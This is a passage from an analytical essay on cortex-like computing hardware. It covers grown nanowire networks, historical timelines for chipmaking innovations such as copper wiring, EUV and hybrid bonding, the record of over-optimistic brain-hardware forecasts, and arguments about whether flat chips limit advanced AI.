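The small number of electrodes severely limits control over a grown network. If the junctions act as fixed resistors, measurements from 16 electrodes can provide at most 120 independent numbers about the network, one for each pair of electrodes. Tau Anzoátegui's largest networks have over 120,000 junctions, so measuring every one from the outside would take at least about 500 electrodes. This may not matter much for reservoir computing. Caravelli and colleagues cite simulations in which a limited number of electrodes performed nearly as well as access to every point in the network.

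Grown networks also differ from one another, so weights trained for one won't suit the next. Each device would need its own training, whereas a chipmaker can train a model once and copy it to millions of printed chips. In Zhu's experiment, feeding 50,000 training pictures through the network took about 11 hours, although accuracy levelled off after about two.

Rager and Webster, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reply that many different arrangements of wires can compute, so a network needn't match a blueprint, which they see as a reason to expect cheap manufacturing. They think the main bottleneck is controlling how the junctions change. They know of no training method that relies only on changes inside the network, and they expect an external computer to train the devices at first. They also note that current networks have mostly short-term memory.

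There is good evidence that circuits can compute reliably even when their parts vary widely. *A Model for Variation- and Fault-Tolerant Digital Logic using Self-Assembled Nanowire Architectures* (Goudarzi, Lakin and colleagues, 2014) simulated reservoirs whose parts varied 100,000 times more than the chip industry's target of 6%. After training, the reservoirs worked perfectly as logic gates and two-bit arithmetic circuits.

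The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while a full list of the cortex's connections would take at least half a million gigabytes. Genes therefore can't specify each synapse, and the brain must wire itself through general rules, chance and learning.

However, growing axons follow chemical signals to particular layers and distant areas, which produces a great deal of large-scale order. Nanowires in a drying drop have nothing comparable to guide them. Two-bit arithmetic and digit recognition can't show whether this lack of guidance matters, because they don't need many specialised areas working together.

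As a nanowire network grows, a signal must pass through more wires to cross it. It needs at least 15 wires of 70 micrometres to cross a millimetre and over 1,400 to cross ten centimetres, a distance that a single long axon can cover. Large networks therefore lack the short paths of "small-world" wiring, which has dense local clusters and only a few steps between any two points. Kendall and colleagues, among others, cite this kind of wiring when they compare nanowire networks to brains. Tau Anzoátegui and colleagues found clusters in their networks, but any wires that connect only to their neighbours will form clusters.

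What a network can do also depends on how long voltage has been applied to it. *Ergodicity, lack thereof, and the performance of reservoir computing with memristive networks* (2023) simulated one network of 1,000 wires after different periods of applied voltage. After less than two seconds, most junctions were still inactive and the network did too little to be useful. Its responses were most varied when conducting paths had just formed across it.

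A designer could print the long-range wires and grow the short ones. But printed crossbars also work best for short connections, and a circuit can set each device in a crossbar separately. To compete, grown wiring would have to fill a three-dimensional volume and make far more contacts per wire than today's flat grown networks do.

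## How long have comparable changes in chipmaking taken?

Cortex-like hardware, whether its wiring is grown or printed, becomes useful only when a factory can make it reliably and somebody buys it. Chipmakers have brought several new materials and methods to that point since the 1980s, and the time those took is a rough guide to how long the next ones might take. The three intervals that matter are from the first laboratory demonstration to a working circuit, to a product on sale, and to wide use in the industry.

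### Seven changes that reached the market

Copper replaced aluminium in chip wiring in the late 1990s. In 1993, IBM researchers demonstrated several levels of copper wire, though with no transistors underneath. Edelstein (2017) says in *One big wire change from 1997 still helping chips achieve tiny scale* that his team at IBM had copper wiring passing product-level tests by 1995. *Copper On-Chip Interconnections* dates the first shipments to June 1998, while IBM's *Copper interconnects* dates them to September 1998. Japanese makers followed one chip generation later, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Adoption of the damascene method to form copper interconnect*, and copper became standard in the 2000s.

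By the early 2000s, the insulator under a transistor's gate had become so thin that current leaked through it. A "high-k" insulator solved this problem because it has the same electrical effect at a greater thickness, and it works best with a metal gate. According to Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors*, Intel's internal research on high-k metal gates ran from about 1996 to 2003. In November 2003, Intel (2003) announced working transistors and aimed to have them in products as early as 2007. It had working processors by January 2007 and put them on sale that November.

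In a FinFET, the channel that carries current is a thin upright fin, so the gate can control it from both sides. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started* traces the design to a 1989 Hitachi transistor but dates the FinFET proposal to 1998. *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET* (Rhodes, 2011) dates the Berkeley research to 1997. Toshiba, IBM and AMD had made a FinFET memory cell by 2008, and Intel sold the first FinFET processors in 2012. TSMC followed in 2014, according to SemiWiki's *FinFET Wiki*.

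Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints finer patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Kinoshita (2005) recalls printing a pattern of lines in 1985 and reporting it the next year to an audience that did not believe it. Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, dates the first full-field test chips to 2008 and the first product, a Samsung phone, to 2019. By the end of 2021, chipmakers were using 127 of the latest machines.

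The memory maker Kioxia, then part of Toshiba, announced a 3D flash prototype in 2007, according to Kioxia's *Technology Development History*. Samsung was the first to mass-produce it, in 2013. By 2017, Samsung and Micron were shipping more bits in 3D flash than in flat flash (New Electronics' *3D structures to dominate the flash memory market*).

Hybrid bonding took longer. A research institute in North Carolina spun off Ziptronix in 2000 to sell its bonding methods, and 3D InCites (2020) calls the result "a technology in search of an application". Sony bought a licence in 2010 for its image sensors. A teardown of a Samsung phone found the first reported commercial use of the copper-to-copper version, in the phone's Sony sensor (Semiconductor Digest, *Insights From Leading Edge*, 2016). By 2020, almost all makers of stacked image sensors had access to it (Image Sensors World, 2020).

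The most recent change is backside power delivery, which moves the power wires behind the transistors. imec's *Backside power delivery* says imec first proposed it in 2019, and eeNews Europe's *imec shows backside power delivery with buried power rails* dates the first demonstration of the connections to 2021. Intel's *PowerVia Test Shows Industry-Leading Performance* (2023) describes a working test chip. Cunningham's *Intel launches Core Ultra Series 3 CPUs* (2026) says the first laptops with the technology went on sale on 27 January 2026.

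The table gives these dates, with the number of years since the first demonstration in brackets.

| Change | Laboratory demonstration | Working circuit | First product | Wide use | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper wiring | 1993 | 1995 (2) | 1998 (5) | about 2003 (10) | Edelstein; IBM |
| High-k metal gates | 2003 | 2007 (4) | 2007 (4) | about 2011 (8) | Intel |
| FinFETs | 1989 | 2008 or earlier (19) | 2012 (23) | 2014 (25) | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan; SemiWiki |
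| EUV lithography | 1985 | 2008 (23) | 2019 (34) | 2021 (36) | Kinoshita; Hofman |
| 3D flash | 2007 | 2007 (0) | 2013 (6) | 2017 (10) | Kioxia; New Electronics |
| Hybrid bonding | 2000 | no clear date | 2016 (16) | 2020 (20) | 3D InCites; Semiconductor Digest; Image Sensors World |
| Backside power | 2021 | 2023 (2) | 2026 (5) | not yet | eeNews Europe; Intel; Cunningham |

The dates when copper and high-k gates came into wide use are rough estimates. The date given for the first demonstration of hybrid bonding is when Ziptronix was founded, though the demonstration may have come a little earlier.

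The median time from demonstration to a working circuit was three years for the six changes with a dated circuit. The median time to a first product was six years, with a range of 4 to 34. The median time to wide use was 15 years, with a range of 8 to 36, excluding backside power, which isn't widely used yet.

### When does the clock start?

These medians depend heavily on when the count starts. In the mid-1980s, IBM was studying a metal that could stop copper from leaking into silicon, and counting from then lengthens copper's time from 5 years to about 13. High-k gates go from 4 years to 11 if the count starts with Intel's private research. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) starts the history of EUV in 1981, which makes it 38 years. Counting from the first working circuit shortens the times.

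| Starting point | Median time to first product | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest related research | 13 years | 6 to 38 |
| First laboratory demonstration | 6 years | 4 to 34 |
| First working circuit (six changes) | 3.5 years | under 1 to 11 |

Some disputed dates matter less. Dating the start of the FinFET to 1998 instead of 1989 cuts its time to market from 23 years to 14, but the median for the seven changes is still six years.

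Four of the seven changes took four to six years from demonstration to product, and the other three took 16, 23 and 34, so the average of 13 years is well above the median. In the quick cases, a large company already had a product that needed the change. For instance, Edelstein writes that aluminium wiring had only one or two chip generations left. The slow changes started long before anyone needed them. According to VerWey, when researchers at AT&T proposed an early form of EUV to the US government in 1986, reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres.

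Cortex-like stacks currently look more like the slow cases, since no product on sale needs 80 tiers of logic.

### The technologies missing from the table

The seven changes are a biased sample because all of them succeeded. Technologies that failed or haven't yet reached a product have no product date to include. This also biases the recent entries toward short times. Backside power is in the table only because it reached products quickly, and a rival idea from 2019 that will take 30 years can't be in it yet.

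Carbon nanotube transistors are the most relevant missing case, because they are a leading candidate for the upper tiers of a stack. Groups at Delft and IBM made the first ones in 1998. In 2013, a Stanford team built a very simple computer out of 178 of them. Stanford University's *Stanford-led Skyscraper-style Chip Design Boosts Electronic Performance by Factor of a Thousand* (2015) described N3XT, a programme across several universities that planned to build nanotube processors and memory directly on top of one another, with millions of vertical connections and layers for cooling.

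In 2019, a group at MIT reported a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, and the move to SkyWater's foundry was under way. Yu (2024), in *Lab-to-Fab Monolithic 3D Integrated Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, explains what that move required. University laboratories often pattern metal by lift-off, in which they deposit the metal over a patterned film, then dissolve the film so that the unwanted metal floats away. Factories avoid this because the loose metal can land elsewhere on the wafer. Yu developed a process without lift-off and adapted it to SkyWater's 200-millimetre wafers, then worked on the transistors' size, variation and reliability until memory built with them matched memory built with silicon transistors on the same wafers.

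Carnegie Mellon University says the December 2025 SkyWater chip described earlier came with a design kit, so other engineers can now design circuits for the process. Nanotubes took 27 years to get from a single transistor to a foundry chip with memory and logic, and they still aren't in a commercial processor.

A technology can also reach the market and then fail, so the release of a first product doesn't show that it succeeded. Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, a fast memory built in stacked layers, in 2015, and Intel began selling it in 2017. It cost much more than flash and never sold well enough to bring the price down. Micron gave up on it in 2021 and Intel in 2022.

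X-ray proximity lithography never got that far. It was the leading candidate to replace existing lithography when EUV research began, but IBM and NTT abandoned it after deciding they couldn't solve the problems with its masks, according to VerWey.

Adding these three cases to the seven raises the median time to a first product from 6 years to 11, even though 3D XPoint counts as quick. The median time to wide use rises from 15 years to 25. Three hand-picked cases can't give a reliable new estimate, but they show that the original seven are biased toward shorter times. In a complete list of promising laboratory devices, more than half would probably never reach wide use, so the median time to wide use would be infinite.

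### What takes so long?

Persuading a factory to accept a new material takes some of the time. Copper damages silicon, so a few stray atoms on shared equipment could have ruined IBM's aluminium chips. IBM's plant in Vermont gave the copper researchers a list of nine obstacles and six weeks to show that they could overcome them. Fear of contamination can also end a project. *Hybrid & Fusion Bonding* (Pleschke and Dragoi, 2026) describes an earlier form of hybrid bonding that filled the gaps between metal pads with a polymer. It worked, but factories were reluctant to adopt it because of the extra steps and the risk to the production line.

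New materials often need new machines. Copper is hard to etch, so chipmakers had to cut trenches in the insulator, fill them with copper by electroplating and polish off the excess. Polishing machines had been in use since the late 1980s, but plating was new to that part of the factory.

Almost everything in EUV had to be new. Its light source fires lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and because air and glass absorb the light, the machine has to use mirrors in a vacuum. EUV could produce a sharp image decades before the machine was fast enough to be worth buying. The prototype that imec received in 2006 exposed one wafer every 20 hours. *EUV lithography* (2018) reports nine an hour in early 2014 and 140 by February 2018. Throughput doubled about once a year for 12 years.

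Each experiment is also slow, because a complete wafer spends months in the factory. A team that waits for each result before starting the next wafer gets only a few attempts a year. Teams learn faster by running batches in parallel and by testing a few steps at a time on partly finished wafers. A monolithic stack would take much longer to make. At the earlier estimate of over four and a half years for 80 tiers, ten successive attempts would take 46 years. Engineers would have to learn mostly from short stacks and hope that the results carried over to tall ones.

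Reliability testing can't wait ten years to find out whether a chip lasts ten years, so engineers heat chips to make them age faster. For many kinds of failure, raising the temperature from *T*₁ to *T*₂ (in kelvins) speeds up ageing by a factor of

exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the failure depends on heat. With a typical value of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C. A standard test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, then represents nearly nine years of use. If *E* is actually 0.4 electronvolts, the same test represents only 16 months. For a new material, engineers don't know *E* in advance and have to measure it for each way the material can fail. After copper passed its first product-level tests in 1995, IBM spent two more years on development and qualification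 before announcing it.

Designers need new software and new ways to find faults too. The first pre-production EUV machine shipped in 2010, but products took nine more years, partly because chipmakers also had to improve masks, light-sensitive films and design software, ASML's Jos Benschop told Hofman. Engineers normally look for faults by getting at the transistors in the lowest layer, but backside power puts wires on both sides of them, which block the way. Intel had to redevelop many of its methods, and its designers hid errors in the test chip to see whether the testers could find them (I-Connect007's *With PowerVia, Intel Achieves a Chipmaking Breakthrough*). In an 80-tier stack, almost every transistor would be buried between wires in the same way.

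Finally, someone has to fund the work until it leads to a product. Intel approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992, 27 years before the first product. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help fund ASML's work for another five years. They could afford to because they were already selling flat chips that would benefit from finer patterns.

Ziptronix had no such customer for its first ten years. Once Sony had paid to develop hybrid bonding for cameras, other products could use it more cheaply. AMD began shipping processors with bonded memory in 2022 (Gwennap, *AMD Ships 3D V-Cache Processors*). In a 2025 presentation, TechSearch International still described high-bandwidth memory, the kind used beside AI accelerators, as a future application of hybrid bonding.

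### Is 10 to 20 years a good rule?

People often say that a new material takes 10 to 20 years to reach the market. The best-known source for this figure is the White House's 2011 plan for the Materials Genome Initiative, a programme to speed up materials research. The plan gives it as the typical time from initial research to first use, with lithium-ion batteries as an example. The figure seems to be based on experience rather than a systematic sample.

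The rule fits the chip industry fairly well. The seven changes took a median of 13 years from the earliest related research. Three took between 10 and 20 years, two took less and two took longer. But the rule only covers materials that were eventually used, so it has the same survivorship bias as the table. It also describes one material at a time.

### How long would several changes take?

A cortex-like stack might need five changes: fine-pitch bonding through dozens of thinned wafers, good transistors made at low temperature, a durable synapse device, cooling inside the stack, and software to design and test the result. A simpler design could bond ordinary silicon tiers instead of making transistors at low temperature, and store its connection strengths in ordinary memory instead of synapse devices.

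The total time is that of the slowest change if the changes happen in parallel, or the sum of their times if each has to wait for the one before. In the estimates below, each change's duration is a random draw from the seven times between demonstration and first product (4, 5, 5, 6, 16, 23 and 34 years).

| Number of changes | Average total in parallel | Average total in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 years | 27 years |
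| 3 | 23 years | 40 years |
| 5 | 27 years | 66 years |

If five changes happen in parallel, there is a 54% chance that at least one takes as long as EUV did. Removing two changes saves four years if they happen in parallel but 26 years if they happen one after another, so a simpler design helps most when the changes depend on one another.

The real process would be somewhere in between, because some steps can overlap and others can't start early. Different groups are already working on bonding, low-temperature transistors and synapse devices, and some of these projects are partway through. But engineers can't test the reliability of a tall stack until they have built one, and the final bonding process depends on the cooling design, because cooling channels restrict where the vertical wires can go. The estimates leave out the time needed to combine the finished parts. They are also too low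 because they come only from projects that succeeded, although AI might shorten future development.

Intermediate products could shorten the total time. AI accelerators already give chipmakers a reason to improve bonding, cooling and design software. If accelerator sales pay for those three changes in time, only the transistors and synapse devices would remain. Even if those two were developed one after the other, the average total would fall from 66 years to 27. Without intermediate products, a step could stall indefinitely because no one would buy the result.

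3D flash gives a separate estimate of how quickly stacks might get taller. Samsung's server drives used 48 layers around the end of 2015, and Micron plans more than 400 for late 2027, a doubling about every four years. At that rate, logic would take 21 years to go from two tiers to 80, and 25 years to reach 160. Counting from AMD's two-tier processors of 2022, it would reach 80 tiers in about 2043 and 160 in about 2047.

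This is probably optimistic, because a tier of logic is much harder to add than a layer of flash. Flash makers also had a reason to build every intermediate height, because each increase gave customers more storage. Stacks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 logic tiers would likewise each have to be worth buying. The first few doublings could still be faster, since memory makers already stack a dozen or more chips.

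## Have forecasts of such hardware been too optimistic?

If logic adds tiers as flash memory did, it will reach 80 tiers in about 2043. Past forecasts of brain-like chips give some idea of how far to trust that date. A forecast counts as too optimistic here only if it named a particular piece of hardware and a date, and the hardware then arrived late or never. This excludes claims that something is coming soon, which have no date to check, and forecasts of human-level AI that don't cover wiring.

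A simple measure of the error compares the time something took with the time the forecaster allowed:

slip ratio = (year it happened − year of forecast) / (year it was due − year of forecast)

A ratio of 1 means the forecast was right, and a ratio of 2 means the hardware took twice as long as predicted. If the hardware still doesn't exist, using 2026 as the arrival year gives a minimum ratio.

Three groups have made such forecasts, for different reasons. AI forecasters and futurists write for the public and lose little if they are wrong. Device researchers and companies need funding or customers, which gives them a reason to promise early dates. Committees of engineers write industry roadmaps to help suppliers have machines and materials ready at the same time, so the dates in them are partly targets.

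### Kurzweil's three-dimensional circuits

The futurist Ray Kurzweil made some of the clearest forecasts. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he describes 2019 as if it had already come, and says that three-dimensional nanotube lattices are "now a prevalent form of computing circuitry". In fact, the most advanced nanotube processor in 2019 was the MIT research chip described earlier. In late 2007, he said that a nanotube circuit was due on the market the following year (Kurzweil, 2007). He probably meant memory from the American company Nantero, which still hadn't reached mass production a decade later.

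The 1999 book also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009 as the industry moved away from single-layer ones. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counts this as correct because most image sensors and tiny mechanical sensors used vertical stacking. But in the same entry he expects through-silicon vias to reach memory in 2012 and microprocessors in 2014, so the kind of stacking that matters for cortical wiring was still to come. Samsung began mass-producing memory modules with these vias in 2014, and Intel sold its first stacked processor in 2020.

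IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* calls scoring Kurzweil's predictions "a difficult and contentious exercise". It prints his own tally, in which 102 of 108 were entirely or essentially correct. The 2010 essay counts 127 of 147 as correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong were much harsher, rating about four in ten of the predictions for 2009 as true or weakly true, and only about a quarter of those for 2019.

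A vaguer forecast by Kurzweil was more accurate. About four years after the book came out, he said that computing would go to the third dimension in "ten or 15 years". Flash memory became three-dimensional in 2013, roughly on time, though it used ordinary silicon and not the molecular circuits he had in mind.

He also predicted the amount of computing power much more accurately than the form it would take. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would do a trillion calculations a second in 2009, and by then a $500 graphics card could do about 0.9 trillion. He expected a supercomputer to reach 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2009, and one did in 2012.

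### What SyNAPSE promised and delivered

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its SyNAPSE programme in 2008 to build brain-like electronics that could be scaled up. One contractor was HRL, a laboratory owned by Boeing and General Motors. HRL's lead researcher said later phases would produce technology with about 100 million neurons and one trillion synapses (Nanowerk, 2008). In 2014, HRL flew a small drone controlled by a chip with 576 neurons.

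IBM's part of the programme got much further. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) announced TrueNorth, a chip with a million neurons. It had 4,096 cores, four times the intermediate target of 1,024 that IBM had committed to.

The final goal, as described in Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone*, was a shoebox-sized machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, using one kilowatt. That many synapses would take about 390,000 TrueNorth chips, which would draw around 27 kilowatts even without the equipment that connects them. Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's team, had a nearer goal of putting 4,096 chips in one rack, with a trillion synapses and a power draw of about four kilowatts. A hundred such racks would have had the 100 trillion synapses, but would have used about 400 kilowatts. The largest TrueNorth system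 that IBM announced had 64 chips.

The final goal had no widely published deadline, so its slip ratio can't be calculated. Intel's 2024 Hala Point system has about a ninth of the neurons in that goal and less than a seven-hundredth of the synapses. It has 11 times as many neurons as HRL predicted for the later phases, but only an eighth as many synapses. Engineers have come much closer to the final goal for neurons than for synapses, which are the harder part of building cortex-like hardware.

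HRL also said in 2009 that its synapse device matched a synaptic density of 10 billion per square centimetre and survived more than 100 million cycles, enough for five to seven years at 10 hertz. But at that rate, 100 million cycles last less than four months. Five to seven years would take 1.6 to 2.2 billion cycles, so the claim holds only if most pulses leave the device unchanged or its true endurance was much higher. The density is also at most a quarter of what a single layer of devices would need to match human cortex.

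### Memristors that were due in 2013

In 2008, researchers at Hewlett-Packard (HP) drew wide attention to memristive devices, which they called memristors. In 2010, HP teamed up with the Korean memory maker Hynix and said it expected to sell memristor memory in about three years, but the product didn't appear. In 2014, HP announced The Machine, a computer designed around memristors, and promised memory modules for 2016. A year later, it switched the design to ordinary DRAM.

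Resistive memory did reach the market in 2013, the year HP had aimed for, when Panasonic began selling small control chips with it built in. HP had a harder task because it wanted to replace flash in bulk storage. Flash makers started stacking memory cells in layers at about the same time, and flash prices fell from roughly $2 a gigabyte in 2010 to around $0.10 in 2020. So part of HP's mistake was to underestimate the competition from flash.

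*The brain of new machine* promised that MoNETA, a brain-like system that relied on hardware from HP's laboratory, would perceive its surroundings and, in some applications, plan how to ensure its own survival. *from cortical computing by greg snyder* (2009), a blog post, predicted that the hardware for brain-like computing would arrive within ten years and that the software would take much longer, but the software came first. The post said a synapse device would have to be a tenth the size of a transistor, because a square centimetre of chip held a billion transistors and the same area of cortex held ten billion synapses. (The human figure is probably 40 to 150 billion.) By 2024, ordinary transistors had passed ten billion per square centimetre, but the chips still weren't wired like a cortex.

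Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, made a similar forecast in 2011. He took HP's 2013 date from a newspaper report and assumed that memristors would cost about as much as flash. He estimated that a brain-sized system would need around 100 trillion memristors, which would cost roughly $200,000 as memory modules. He thought it could run a million times faster than a brain, perhaps on a megawatt. But a machine as efficient as the brain would need 20 megawatts at that speed, so his forecast implied hardware 20 times more efficient than the brain.

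Twelve years later, Cannell wrote that memristors had been overhyped and had crashed, though research continued. He gave himself credit for predicting that computers would become much more parallel and that AI would first make money from text. That credit seems fair, but neither prediction depended on memristors.

Cannell's 2013 date came from HP, and the dates for stacked chips in Kurzweil's 2010 essay likewise reflected expectations in the industry. When AI forecasters repeat a company's mistaken schedule, counting their errors separately from the company's would exaggerate the evidence of bias.

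### Promises to simulate a brain

In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a human brain could be built within ten years. His Blue Brain Project in Switzerland aimed to have a simulation on the scale of the human neocortex running by 2018, according to Kurzweil's 2010 essay. Markram then helped launch the EU's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. Neither project simulated a whole human brain in biological detail. Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons.

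Under a looser definition, Blue Brain's forecast would have been met six years early. In 2012, IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used 1.6 million processor cores to simulate 530 billion very simple neurons, more than a human brain has, with 137 trillion synapses. However, the simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time.

These forecasts concern models running on supercomputers, so they are weak evidence about chipmaking. The Human Brain Project's hardware plans went better. The project supported SpiNNaker and the wafer-scale BrainScaleS machines, and SpiNNaker reached its planned million processor cores in 2018.

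### Roadmaps for vertical wiring

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors set out what chipmakers thought they would need over the next 15 years. Papers on chip stacking often quoted its 2009 edition, which put the pitch of vias between large circuit blocks at 4 to 8 micrometres for 2012 to 2015. In 2022, AMD's first processors with bonded memory had a pitch of about nine micrometres, and TSMC plans to reach 4.5 micrometres in 2028. The 2017 estimate mentioned earlier, that factories could mass-produce vias at a pitch of 2 to 2.5 micrometres, was reasonable for image sensors but at least 11 years too early for processors.

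Forecasts for manufacturing changes other than stacking have also been too optimistic. In 2001, Intel and its partners expected to make chips with EUV lithography by about 2005, which was 14 years too early. Intel's forecasts were more accurate for changes for which it already had a product. It met its target date for high-k metal gates. In 2021 it promised backside power for 2024, but was about two years late.

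| Forecast | Made | Due | Happened | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-k gates on sale (Intel) | 2003 | 2007 | 2007 | 1 |
| Nanotube lattices prevalent (Kurzweil) | 1999 | 2019 | not yet | over 1.3 |
| Backside power on sale (Intel) | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 | 1.7 |
| 3D chips in common use (Kurzweil), judged by flash | 1999 | 2009 | 2017 | 1.8 |
| Memory with through-silicon vias | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 | 2 |
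| Via pitch of 8 micrometres or less (roadmap) | 2009 | 2015 | after 2022 | over 2.2 |
| Processors with through-silicon vias | 2010 | 2014 | 2020 | 2.5 |
| EUV in production (Intel and partners) | 2001 | 2005 | 2019 | 4.5 |
| Memristor memory on sale (HP) | 2010 | 2013 | cancelled | no upper limit |

The median slip ratio is about two. This is only a rough guide because it comes from nine hand-picked cases, and it is probably too high for chipmaking as a whole, since famous failures are easier to find than forecasts that came true. The two smallest errors in company forecasts were for changes that Intel had already committed to putting in its next processors, whereas no one has made a comparable commitment to cortex-like hardware.

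### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

People have also underestimated how long chips would keep improving. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* says that by 2020, transistor features would be a few atoms thick and Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, would have ended. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil agrees with people who gave Moore's law about 12 more years. Yet chipmakers were still shrinking transistors in 2026. Fourmilab's review of the book says that every earlier argument for an end to the growth of computing power had proved wrong. That claim is too sweeping, because clock speeds nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s, although total computing power kept growing.

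The people closest to manufacturing were more accurate. Around 2004, the chairman of the industry roadmap said chipmakers could keep up with Moore's law for at least another 15 to 20 years. Chips kept gaining transistors over that period, although each generation took longer and cost more.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, was too cautious when he predicted in 1988 that a $1,000 personal computer would reach ten trillion operations a second by 2030. A comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) quotes the prediction. By 2020, a $500 graphics card could do about 20 trillion, so the slip ratio (actual time divided by predicted time) is roughly 0.8.

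Stacked memory also did better than many people expected. Some engineers thought flash would stop at around 300 layers, but Micron now plans to exceed that. High-bandwidth memory was an expensive part for a few graphics cards in 2015 and is now standard on leading AI accelerators.

These errors are connected because flat chips and flash kept improving for longer than Kurzweil and HP expected, which gave customers less reason to pay for nanotubes or memristors. A forecaster can therefore understand the limits of an existing technology well and still be badly wrong about when its replacement will arrive.

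### How accurate are technology forecasts in general?

Extrapolating trends works fairly well for products that are already being made. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the early part of a technology's history, then predicted the rest. The best was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as good. Errors grew the further ahead the formulas predicted, at a rate that implies a typical error of less than a factor of two in cost after 20 years.

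That accuracy doesn't carry over to cortex-like hardware, because 80-tier logic has no production history. The 62 technologies had all been made and sold for long enough to have price records. Using the growth in flash layers to forecast logic assumes that one product will follow another's trend, which Nagy and colleagues didn't test.

Shannon Fye and colleagues, also in 2013, checked several hundred technology forecasts against what happened, and their results were less pessimistic than the table. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Numerical methods best predicted when something would happen, while experts best predicted whether it would happen at all. The optimism about brain-like hardware may therefore be specific to this field, or to the well-publicised promises that people remember.

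People are more consistently optimistic about their own projects. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, 37 psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took about 55. Fewer than a third finished by the date they predicted. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as possible, their average estimate was 49 days. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 large computing projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One project in six ran about 200% over budget and nearly 70% over schedule.

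The delays in both studies are shorter than the median in the table, as one would expect. A student knows that a thesis is possible and roughly what it involves. HP had to make a new device reliable while a competing product became cheaper, and nobody could be sure HP would succeed. Research on ordinary projects therefore probably understates the risk for cortex-like hardware.

### What forecasts are open now?

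Several forecasts for parts of such hardware have not yet come due. Micron's 400-layer flash is due in the second half of 2027 and TSMC's finer bonds in 2028. Near-term product plans like these tend to slip only a little. Boahen's estimate that a working chip based on his dendrite-like transistors is about a decade away is more like the earlier research promises. Doubling it, in line with the median slip ratio, would give about 20 years, but the chip might never be built.

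Other claims are too vague to score. In December 2014, an article in Slate argued that 3D printing could produce both the dense wiring of an artificial brain and the channels to cool it. The author admitted that the technology for working artificial neurons and connections didn't exist yet, but wrote that it "isn't that far away", without giving a date that could be checked.

The best-known AI forecasts based on the brain, by Moravec and later by Ajeya Cotra, estimate how much computing an AI system would need. They don't forecast when anyone will build hardware wired like the cortex, so they can't have underestimated how long that will take. Leaving it out could still be a mistake if human-level AI turns out to need such hardware.

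## Do forecasts of advanced AI depend on cortex-like hardware?

A forecast that ignores cortical wiring could be wrong if human-level AI is impossible on flat chips, or if it is possible but too expensive to matter. Tim Dettmers, who develops ways to run large language models with less memory, has argued that it is impossible on such chips. Other forecasters treat hardware mainly as a cost, and some think a single existing computer could be enough for human-level AI.

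### The argument that flat chips will run out

Tim Dettmers wrote on the forum LessWrong in 2020 that intelligence is a matter of computing power and that no classical computer will ever compute as densely as the brain. He argued that silicon built that densely would overheat, and that factories couldn't make it even if someone solved the cooling. As evidence of the manufacturing problem, he cited stacked memory, which he said had only a couple of extra layers and barely economic yields. He also argued that using more machines wouldn't help much, because signals can't travel faster than light and large clusters waste more and more of their power. He expected chips to hit their physical limits within a couple of years, with about a hundredfold increase in capability still to come.

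The manufacturing claims look weak now. Flash memory has hundreds of layers, and the earlier calculation suggests that a cortex-sized stack would overheat only if it used about 10,000 times as much power as a brain. His conclusion also relies on a strict definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), under which a system must never make a "silly" mistake that a competent person would avoid. If AI only had to solve problems better than the average person, he would have roughly agreed with a colleague's more conventional forecast. Under the strict definition, he thought only quantum computers had a real chance of achieving AGI. They might overtake classical computers in 2035, and he expected that if AGI hadn't arrived by about 2037, it never would.

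In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers puts more weight on moving data. A computer has to bring distant pieces of information together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make the combining more efficient, but the data still has to travel, which is why a processor's larger caches (its on-chip memories) are slower than its small ones even though they use the same technology. He says a designer could easily build a chip capable of ten quintillion operations a second, but couldn't keep it supplied with data. The earlier energy figures support his argument, since fetching a one-byte number from an accelerator's memory takes about 300 times as much energy as multiplying by it.

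He adds that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. For years, better GPUs provided that growth. In his view, their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from one-time improvements, such as storing numbers with fewer bits. He expects optimising whole racks of chips to stop helping in 2026 or 2027, and says scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

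This later argument doesn't depend on the brain's wiring. If it is right, shorter data paths would be valuable, which is a reason to build chips upwards, but Dettmers expects stacked memory and better packaging to help only modestly.

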